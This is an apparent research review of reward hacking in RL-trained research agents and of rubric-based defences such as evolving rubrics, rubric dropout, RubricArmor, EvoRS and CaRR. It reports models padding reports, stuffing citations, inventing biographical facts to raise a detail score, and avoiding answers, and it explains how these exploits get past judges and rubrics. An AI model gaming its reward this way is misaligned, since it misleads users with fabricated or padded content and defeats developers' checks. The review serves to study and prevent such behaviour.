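The closest match to padding in a controlled experiment is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where a model was trained to write biographies. The reward had three parts, including one for detail and one for correctness. In runs without a monitor to catch reward hacking, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The total reward still looked good because the gain in detail made up for the drop in correctness.

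The model had learned to fill its biographies with exact dates, draft positions, award years and the names of institutions, many of them false. It also added lists of invented examples, and the scoring program extracted each example as a separate claim. Measuring a research report by counting its claims is therefore risky, because a model can learn to raise the count. Only the runs without a monitor produced such extreme detail. The research agents lack a similar comparison between runs with and without a monitor.

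| Model | Task | What grew during training | What other measures showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Cited reports | Unknown for the reports themselves | Scores rose on all four benchmarks |
| O-Researcher | Cited reports | Response length, searches and pages opened | DeepResearch Bench grades the same four qualities as the reward |
| AgentCPM-Report | Cited reports | Writing steps and subsections | Scores rose, partly on criteria like those used in training |
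| Biography model | Biographies | Specific details | Correctness fell by about half |

Developers expect these problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, warns that research agents in training may earn higher scores with longer reports and may copy abstracts word for word. It recommends a length penalty and plagiarism detection, but gives no measurements of either problem.

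None of the studies of the three research agents in the table includes a controlled demonstration of citation stuffing or length padding, though one may exist elsewhere. DR Tulu's branched run came closest because it changed the reward while keeping the agent and the questions the same. But it removed a reward that checks whether sources support claims, rather than an unchecked bonus for citations or length.

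## Rubrics that change during training

If an agent starts earning points with useless citations or padding, developers can change the rubric until those habits no longer earn points. DR Tulu's developers did this throughout training, using a language model that read the agent's reports and wrote new criteria in response. One later method hides some criteria at random, another attacks the rubric before training begins, and a third revises the whole scoring system every few steps. Of the four methods, only DR Tulu's was tested on an agent that searches.

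### How DR Tulu's rubric changes

Each of DR Tulu's training questions has its own rubric, in which some criteria are permanent and others come and go. Shao and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for the question and passes the top ten results to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes the permanent criteria from them. Its instructions ask for at least five essential criteria, each combining several precise requirements.
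2. When the question comes up in training, the agent writes eight reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. A positive criterion describes a strength that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and a negative one describes a fault. If the rubric already covers the important differences, GPT-4.1 can add nothing.
4. The judge marks all eight reports on the permanent, surviving and new criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
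5. The program deletes any changing criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up.

About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 questions came with ready-made rubrics, which took the place of the search-based criteria.

The method addresses faults that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. If two of the eight reports copy passages from their sources, a new criterion against copying lowers their scores in the same update. But the criterion applies only to that question, and each question appeared only about once every 275 steps. GPT-4.1 has to detect the copying again on other questions.

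Such a criterion may also be hard for the judge to apply. GPT-4.1 can detect copying because it receives the search results, but the judge doesn't receive them. Unless the criterion quotes the copied passage, the judge has nothing to compare the report with.

### The test with stray Python code

In a small experiment with the evolving criteria, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. The rubric started with one criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique.

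Some responses contained Python code. One script loads a file of survey responses and looks for similar answers, so the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire. When the rubric could change, new negative criteria penalized irrelevant code, and fewer responses contained code than in a run with the original criterion alone.

The conditions were favorable, though. Stray code is easy to spot in the text, and with only one question, the criteria applied at every step instead of once every 275 steps. The original rubric also ignored the code, so a penalty didn't have to outweigh any gain from it, as it would with padding.

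### General, closed-book and search-based criteria

The permanent criteria also matter, because the pruning rule never removes them. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric (general, closed-book and search-based) by training an early version of DR Tulu on scientific questions for 500 steps with each. The general rubric was the same for every question and asked for comprehensiveness, thorough discussion, factual accuracy and coherence. A language model wrote the other two kinds for each question, the closed-book rubrics from memory and the search-based rubrics after a search.

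| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ScholarQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 80.6 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book rubrics | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 55.6 |
| Search-based rubrics | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 82.8 | 56.7 |

The general rubric raised the score on ScholarQA, which grades citations, by 7.2 points and lowered the other three scores by 1.5 to 3.6. Shao and colleagues write that the rubric did worse than no reinforcement learning, but the averages are almost equal, only because the gain on ScholarQA offsets the three losses.

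We would expect this from an agent that learned to cite in a way graders like and improved at little else. The citation reward is a likely cause, since it normally stayed on throughout comparison runs this short. The rubric's instruction to cover content "as comprehensively as possible" invites padding and may have added to the problem. But the agent also trained only on scientific questions, which could explain some of the losses elsewhere.

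Search-based rubrics mostly prevented those losses, although the ResearchQA score still fell by 1.7 points. One reason may be that their criteria are harder to meet by accident. A passing mention of benchmarks is enough to meet the criterion "discuss benchmarks", but not one that names two particular benchmarks. A language model counted specific content of this kind in 56% of the search-based criteria, 52% of the evolving criteria, 22% of the closed-book criteria and none of the general ones.

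The same model, which could search the web, rated the specific claims in the evolving criteria 100% accurate, compared with 97% for the initial search-based criteria and 94% for the closed-book ones. It had instructions not to mark down claims it couldn't verify, so the perfect score doesn't mean it confirmed every claim.

### What the evolving criteria added

In a longer comparison of 2,500 steps, Shao and colleagues trained one agent with only the initial search-based criteria and another with those plus evolving criteria. The evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the difference grew during training. Both agents did better than one trained on random rewards, so further training alone doesn't explain the gains.

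Shao and colleagues attribute the extra 2 points to new knowledge that the agent found and GPT-4.1 turned into criteria. The negative criteria may have helped too, but the experiment added both kinds together. It also didn't test the rule for deciding which criteria to keep. The higher benchmark scores aren't evidence of less stuffing or padding, because there are no figures for the length or citations of the two agents' reports.

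### Does the rule keep criteria that an agent can exploit?

The standard deviation measures how much the reports differ on a criterion, whether or not a reader would care about the difference. For a yes-or-no criterion, it is highest when half the reports qualify. Here is an invented set of changing criteria for the question about corporate social responsibility:

| Criterion | Reports that qualify, out of 8 | Standard deviation | Kept? |
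|---|---|---|---|
| Explains which stakeholders each standard serves | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Cites several sources for each main claim | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Discusses exceptions and special cases | 5 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Dates the main changes in the rules | 3 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Fault: copies text from sources | 2 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Points out where sources disagree | 1 | 0.33 | No |
| Fault: repeats the introduction | 0 | 0.00 | No |

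The rule keeps the criterion about several sources, which an agent can meet by citation stuffing, and the criterion about exceptions, which it can meet by adding a paragraph. The exceptions criterion closely resembles an example of a good positive criterion in GPT-4.1's instructions. The rule drops the criterion about disagreement between sources because only one report met it.

The rule can also delete a negative criterion because the criterion worked. For example, if the agent stops repeating its introduction, all eight reports get the same mark and the rule deletes the criterion. Repeating the introduction then carries no penalty on that question until GPT-4.1 flags it again.

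A habit that all eight reports share is even harder to correct. GPT-4.1's instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to every report, and the same penalty on every report would cancel out in GRPO anyway. The method therefore has to catch an exploit while some reports still lack it.

Some evidence suggests that giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ can backfire. Yang and colleagues tested a method that does this, POW3R, on medical models that don't search. Late in training, the POW3R model scored 27.0% under their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28.2% for a model trained with an unchanged rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight may fall on the criteria the model is learning to game.

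That difference is small and comes from one run of each kind. Yang and colleagues also left out the smoothing used in the original POW3R. DR Tulu has permanent criteria as well, which should limit the damage. One could test DR Tulu's rule directly by training a second agent with five changing criteria kept at random and comparing how the two agents cite.

### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues published their own remedy, rubric dropout, in August 2026. At each training step, the program hides a new random share of each rubric's criteria, always leaving at least three, and calculates the score from the rest. It scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so none wins by getting an easier subset.

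Dropout is aimed at shortcuts that depend on one criterion, such as a stock summary that always earns the point for good organization. Suppose two answers would each lead their group by 4 points on the full rubric. The first gets its lead from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second from four criteria worth 1 point each. If the program hides each criterion with a probability of 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. In general:

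average lead = (1 − f) × (full lead)

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + w₂²δ₂² + … + wₖ²δₖ²)

In this formula, f is the probability of hiding a criterion, w is its weight, and δ is how far the answer's mark on that criterion is above or below the group's average. The variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues argue that the noisier signal slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

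By the same calculation, dropout would do little to slow an agent that pads its report to pick up a point here and there, because that agent's lead is like the second answer's. Dropout also never penalizes padding. When the program hides the criterion that a padded paragraph meets, the report only misses the points it would have gained.

Without dropout, the gap between the training judge's score and Claude's widened from 29 points to as much as 44 in the 8-billion-parameter medical run. The table gives Claude's scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, late in training.

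| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In the largest science model, 50% dropout reduced the average gap between the judges over the same steps from 37.2 to 29.5 points. In the largest medical model, it reduced the gap only from 40.3 to 38.4.

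The medical gains may be mostly chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, which gave the largest medical gain in the table, and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size, so they are more convincing.

Dropout slowed the decline in science but didn't stop it. The score Claude gave the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, above the dropout model's late average of 57.4. Finding that peak requires only occasional tests with a stronger judge. The researchers didn't use Claude to grade every answer because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

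Dropout adds little computation because the judge still marks every criterion in a single call, and the score on the full rubric stayed within about a point of the ordinary run's. Hiding 60% of the criteria was too much, and the medical model scored slightly below the one trained without dropout.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, so hiding one may leave another that rewards the same shortcut. In one medical rubric, three criteria required the upper age limit of an elbow injury. If two criteria are duplicates, 50% dropout hides both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. In the main comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8 again depends on the weaker of the two medical runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces the difference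 to about 0.9.

None of these models searched, and on criteria about citations, Claude accepted at most 1% of their answers, with or without dropout. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dropout would reduce citation stuffing. Dropout also wouldn't affect the separate citation reward in an agent like DR Tulu.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before the agent learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, in which a group of language models take turns attacking and repairing a rubric. The method is meant to address criteria that are missing or too vague.

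An attacker writes a bad answer designed to get full marks under the current rubric. If the judge gives it full marks, another model checks that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer confirms that the useful criteria are still there. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

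In the simplest example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the continent.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from RubricArmor scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one set of tests.

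Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three chat models on 2,000 ordinary user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. With one model, a competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after adjustment for length (31.9% against 33.6%). They call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike the dropout experiment, this one didn't track a training score and a reference score over time, so it can't show whether the models eventually found other weaknesses.

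RubricArmor hasn't been tested on research agents, and it could miss much of their reward hacking because it counts an attack as successful only if the bad answer gets full marks. Padding that raises a report's score from 0.40 to 0.58 wouldn't count, yet GRPO would reinforce it. Useless citations are also hard to find this way unless the model that checks for defects can open the sources. And because RubricArmor repairs rubrics before training, it has no way to correct an exploit that the attacker missed.

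### Changing how points are counted

Points earned on other criteria can make up for a serious fault, so *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) changes how the criteria are scored and combined as well as the criteria themselves.

Researchers compared several ways of scoring the same writing samples. Twenty of the samples showed signs of reward hacking, such as fabricated authority. On average, a checklist gave these twenty 0.958 out of 1, a judge that rated quality on a continuous scale gave them 0.709, and a scorer that only deducted points for flaws gave them 0.423.

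EvoRS can multiply a quality score by a flaw score. Suppose a report with invented authorities earns 0.80 on ten equally weighted criteria. Adding an eleventh criterion that forbids them lowers the score only to 0.73, which may still exceed the score of an honest report at 0.65. Multiplying 0.80 by a flaw score of 0.423 lowers it to 0.34. The same multiplication would sharply lower the score of an honest report that the flaw scorer misjudged, so each change needs testing.

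Every five training steps, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 reads recent answers and their scores. If it finds a problem, it proposes several changes to the reward. The system then scores the same answers with the current reward and with each proposed one. It adopts a change only if it corrects the problem without spoiling the scores of good answers or removing useful differences between them. At step 25 of one writing run, the agent found template-like answers with unsupported details and visible word counts, and the system adopted stricter wording for three of the six criteria.

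Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and another on roleplay. They compared EvoRS with other rewards, including an adaptation of DR Tulu's method. The hacking rate is the percentage of outputs that showed predefined patterns of reward hacking. The auditors didn't know which method had produced each output.

| Training reward | Writing quality | Writing hacking rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking rate |
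|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

The adapted DR Tulu method produced less hacking than the fixed rubrics on the writing task but more on the roleplay task, and on both tasks the rate was higher than before training. This suggests that adding criteria is not enough to prevent hacking. But the experiment is a weak test of DR Tulu itself, because the adapted version started from a general rubric for the task instead of criteria based on a search.

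When Li and colleagues allowed EvoRS to change only the criteria, its roleplay score dropped from 65.7 to 61.2. When they used the final version of the reward from the start of another run, the score was 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's. If that result holds up, researchers can't simply reuse a reward repaired during one run for the next, perhaps because each version corrects the habits a model has at that stage.

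The frequent rubric changes increased training time only modestly. On writing tasks, an average step took about 802 seconds with EvoRS, compared with 718 for the adapted DR Tulu method and 511 for the single fixed rubric.

Li and colleagues didn't test EvoRS on models that use tools. For a research agent, the hardest exploit to catch would be citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support, because the mismatch wouldn't show in the report or its scores. The paper's overview of scoring methods includes one that checks each claim against its source, but none of the methods EvoRS could add in the experiments did this.

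## Tying the reward to checked evidence

Even when a cited source exists, a judge has to read it to tell whether it supports the claim. Some newer rewards give points only for statements that the cited text confirms. This check is easiest when a question has one right answer, because the judge can then also check whether the evidence leads to that answer.

### One question, four facts

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer hard factual questions by searching the web. Such training usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an agent can be rewarded for guessing or for following only the last clue or two. Their reward, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), also depends on how the agent reached its answer.

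Here is an invented question, much easier than the ones used in training. A physicist born in Warsaw had a daughter who shared a Nobel Prize with her husband. In which city was the husband born? The physicist is Marie Curie, the daughter is Irène Joliot-Curie, her husband is Frédéric Joliot-Curie, and the answer is Paris. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and leaves the names blank:

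1. The physicist was born in Warsaw.
2. The daughter was the physicist's child.
3. The daughter shared a Nobel Prize with her husband.
4. The husband was born in the city.

After the agent answers, a judge applies three checks to each fact. The final response must name everyone and everything the fact involves. The text the agent retrieved from its cited pages must fully support the fact with those names filled in. And the fact must connect to the final answer through other supported facts. Fact 4 leads from Paris to Frédéric, fact 3 to Irène, fact 2 to Marie Curie and fact 1 to Warsaw. The rubric reward is the share of facts that pass all three checks.

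A wrong answer gets a total reward of 0. A correct one gets:

0.7 + 0.3 × (its rubric reward ÷ the highest rubric reward in the group)

Suppose these five responses are in the same group:

| Response | Facts that count | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: names all three people and Paris, with a source for every fact | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| B: names only Frédéric and Paris, with a source for his birthplace | 1 of 4 | 0.775 |
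| C: B plus ten more pages about French physics | 1 of 4 | 0.775 |
| D: B plus Joseph Rotblat as the physicist, with a source for his birth in Warsaw | 1 of 4 | 0.775 |
| E: A, but with Lyon as the answer | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The ten stray pages in C add no reward because the response still doesn't name the people in the other three facts. The extra citation in D is accurate, since Rotblat was a physicist born in Warsaw, but no supported fact connects him to Frédéric or Paris.

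Citing irrelevant pages doesn't lower the reward either. The judge also pools the text from all the cited pages, so a fact can count even if its citation is attached to the wrong sentence. An agent could therefore cite every page it had opened, since some of them might support its claims. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues have the program extract no more than 20 cited pages per response.

### Fewer shortcuts and better-supported answers

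Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, using either CaRR or the usual right-or-wrong reward. They tested the models on four sets of hard search questions (BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA). The table gives average accuracy in percent. The token limit is how much text the agent can read and write per question. During reinforcement learning, it was 64,000 tokens.

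| Model and token limit | Before reinforcement learning | Right-or-wrong reward | CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 64,000 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4 billion, 128,000 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30 billion, 64,000 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30 billion, 128,000 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved the agents' performance at the limit used in training, but at twice that limit, they did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Under that reward, the agents made fewer tool calls as training went on, whereas with CaRR the number rose after an early dip.

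They also counted citations and supported facts for the larger model, using BrowseComp questions that all three versions answered correctly. These questions had 10.1 facts on average.

| Version | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

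The CaRR agent cited more pages, but this doesn't look like citation stuffing. It connected about 1.2 facts to the answer per cited page, compared with 1.1 for the agent trained on the right-or-wrong reward. Useless extra pages would have lowered that ratio. But the count relies on the same kind of check as the training reward, so it would miss any trick that also got past the judge. Even with CaRR, only about half the facts passed all three checks on questions the agent got right.

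The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 95.1% of 164 facts. Those facts came from only ten attempts by the larger model, all made before reinforcement learning, so it could not yet have learned the judge's weaknesses.

### What happened without each check

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and retrained the smaller model. These are average accuracies at the 128,000-token limit:

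| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| No requirement to name everyone and everything | 34.3 |
| No requirement to connect facts to the answer | 31.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 28.7 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Without the connection requirement, the agent learned to earn reward for facts unrelated to its answer, as in response D. This behavior is close to citation stuffing. The agent used search, and the comparison run differed in one part of the reward. But the accuracy figures don't show how often the agent did this, and its task was to find a short answer rather than write a report.

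Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones was worse than having no rubric. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the wrong answer with good evidence and get 0.3 each, while the other six exceed the length limit and get 0. The group's average is 0.075, so GRPO reinforces both wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues say this happened often early in training. Giving the rubric reward only to correct answers prevents it, but the agent then learns nothing from good research that ends in a wrong answer.

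### From evidence to question

CaRR works because its synthetic questions contain the facts to be checked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, which leave some of their requirements unstated. In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead collect the evidence first and then write a question to fit it.

Their program starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model divides the topic into narrower questions, retrieves documents for each one and divides those questions again, up to three levels below the topic. This produces an evidence tree with about 55 questions. For corporate reporting, one branch might run from "Who uses these reports?" to "What do investors look for in them?"

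The model then picks about five of the narrowest questions and combines them into one research question with a rubric of about seven criteria. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, which the judge sees when it marks the report, but logical criteria, which cover comparisons and conclusions, have no such documents. A second model, GPT-5.1, checks each research question and its rubric. It revised 91.5% of these pairs and rejected 7.9%, which left 9,064 questions for training.

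Because the question and rubric come from the same tree, the rubric's criteria should match what the question covers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested the rubrics on 750 reports, pairing each with a copy in which three to five facts had been changed. The original scored higher 93.9% of the time under the tree-based rubrics, compared with 86.8% under rubrics written after a search on the finished question. A similar test that added useless paragraphs or citations instead of changing facts would show whether these rubrics resist padding and stuffing.

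Padding could still raise the score, because the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4 and its instructions allow a 1 for an answer that is mostly generic. With seven equally weighted criteria, one vague sentence that earns a 1 on an unmet criterion would add about 0.036 to the rubric score. The instructions also rule out credit for merely mentioning a related topic under a factual criterion, so a careful judge might give the sentence a 0.

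### A citation reward that counts sources

DeepRubric's total reward is 50% rubric score, 20% format, 20% citations and 10% searching. The citation part is adapted from the formula that Shao and colleagues used for DR Tulu. It keeps the 60% for how well citations support claims but changes the other 40%, which DR Tulu gave for the share of valid IDs. In DeepRubric, this second part is:

v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

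Here v is the share of valid IDs, and m is the share of cited passages that aren't trivially short. d measures how well the citations are spread through the report, and n is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

The term m closes a small loophole by making it useless to attach a citation to a word or two. But n rewards the number of sources directly, which DR Tulu's formula didn't do. Suppose a report contains the sentence about securities law from the first section and cites only one legal paper, which confirms it. Adding the four useless sources raises n from 1/6 to 5/6. If d doesn't change, the citation reward rises by about 0.053 and the total by about 0.011.

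Such a small gain could still matter under GRPO when the other scores are nearly tied. But the limit of six keeps the incentive from growing, and long research reports usually cite more sources than that. The larger weakness is that uncited filler can still raise the reward, as it could with DR Tulu's formula.

### DeepRubric's results

Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 140 steps and compared it with DR Tulu after 1,900 steps of training. The last two columns give citation precision and recall on ScholarQA.

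| Model | ScholarQA | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The two finished models perform about equally well, but DeepRubric needed roughly 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. Part of the difference comes from faster local search, but DeepRubric also needed only about a seventh as many rollouts. DR Tulu kept improving after that point, and at step 4,000 it averaged 69.8 on the three benchmarks, against 68.3 for DeepRubric. The evidence tree therefore greatly reduced the compute needed for training, but it did not produce a better agent than DR Tulu's longest run.

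A comparison that changed only the rubrics gives clearer evidence for the tree. After 75 steps, the average was 67.1 with the full method, 65.6 without GPT-5.1's revisions, 64.8 with rubrics written from memory, and 63.3 with rubrics written after a search. But search-based rubrics did better than rubrics written from memory in DR Tulu's experiment, so giving the rubric writer some search results doesn't reliably help.

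Training for more than about one pass through the 9,000 questions did not help and sometimes lowered the scores. With twice as many questions, the model kept improving and reached an average score of 69.4 after 280 steps. One possible reason is that repeating a question gives the agent another chance to learn what that question's rubric rewards, but a simpler kind of overfitting would produce the same results.

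### DR Tulu 2 and simulated search

DR Tulu's successor, described in *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, 2026), also generates questions from documents. A research agent explores a collection of documents, then writes a question and a verifier for grading answers to it. The system predicts what an agent would search for when answering the question and downloads the relevant web pages once. During training, the agent searches these stored pages instead of the live web.

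The developers built three such environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in them by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate a stronger model. The trained model averaged 49.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. In a separate comparison, training in simulation raised accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%, while training on the live web raised it to 35.4%.

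In *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026), the developer, Ai2, reports search fees of $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web. The agent could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt, up from ten for the first DR Tulu.

Stored pages would also make research on citation stuffing easier. An outside grader could read exactly the text the agent saw, even if the live page had changed since. Developers could remove every page that supports a particular claim and see whether the agent cites something else for it. The three-agent experiment proposed earlier needs questions with no supporting page, and developers could create them this way.

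However, the headline results are accuracy scores, which are little help in detecting stuffing or padding. An agent can get an answer right and still attach four useless sources to it. A short answer also doesn't show whether the agent can choose the most important findings, explain why sources disagree or leave out what the reader doesn't need.

### Avoiding the answer

A reward can fail even when it checks answers against a key. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026) found that training Search-R1, an agent that answers short factual questions, with word-overlap F1 as the reward collapsed because the agent began to avoid answering. Adding penalties for particular actions fixed this.

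A penalty for giving no answer could help because F1 can give a wrong answer and a missing answer the same score. If the correct answer is "Paris", the response "Paris, France" has an F1 of 0.67, since only one of its two words matches. The response "Lyon" and an empty response both have an F1 of 0. If half of a group answers "Lyon" and the other half doesn't answer, every score is 0 and GRPO doesn't favor attempting an answer. A penalty of 0.1 for giving no answer would make the attempts score higher.

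Giving wrong and missing answers the same reward doesn't fully explain the collapse, because exact match would do that too. CaRR also gives both 0. Pham and colleagues' penalty for copying also led their model to refuse most questions. A reward that checks what an agent writes also needs to discourage it from writing too little.

### What readers need that a check can't measure

Developers disagree about how much training on short answers helps with reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* (2026), the conference version of the DR Tulu paper, says that such training does not extend to realistic long-form tasks. Zhang and colleagues call it an effective proxy. Their larger model was never trained on long reports during reinforcement learning, but its score on DeepResearch Bench still rose from 37.5 to 42.0 with CaRR and to 39.3 with the right-or-wrong reward.

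Some of the skill carries over, probably because both tasks require persistent searching. But that test doesn't check sources, so we can't tell from the result whether the agent's more careful use of citations carried over too.

One could adapt CaRR's rule to reports by giving points for a factual criterion only if the sentence that meets it cites a supporting source. In the CSR example, a report would get credit for saying that SASB is aimed mainly at investors only if the cited page confirmed it. This would remove the reward for many unsupported additions, but a true, well-sourced paragraph that no reader needs could still earn points.

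The rule would also fail to reward much of what makes a report useful. A reader deciding between narrow and broad CSR reporting may want a recommendation for a particular company. No single source is likely to contain one, so the agent has to draw it from several sources and explain its reasoning. If only directly sourced statements earned points, the agent would score better by listing facts and leaving out the conclusion. Even in DeepRubric, which starts from evidence, 41.6% of the criteria are logical ones with no supporting documents, so the judge has to assess the reasoning itself.
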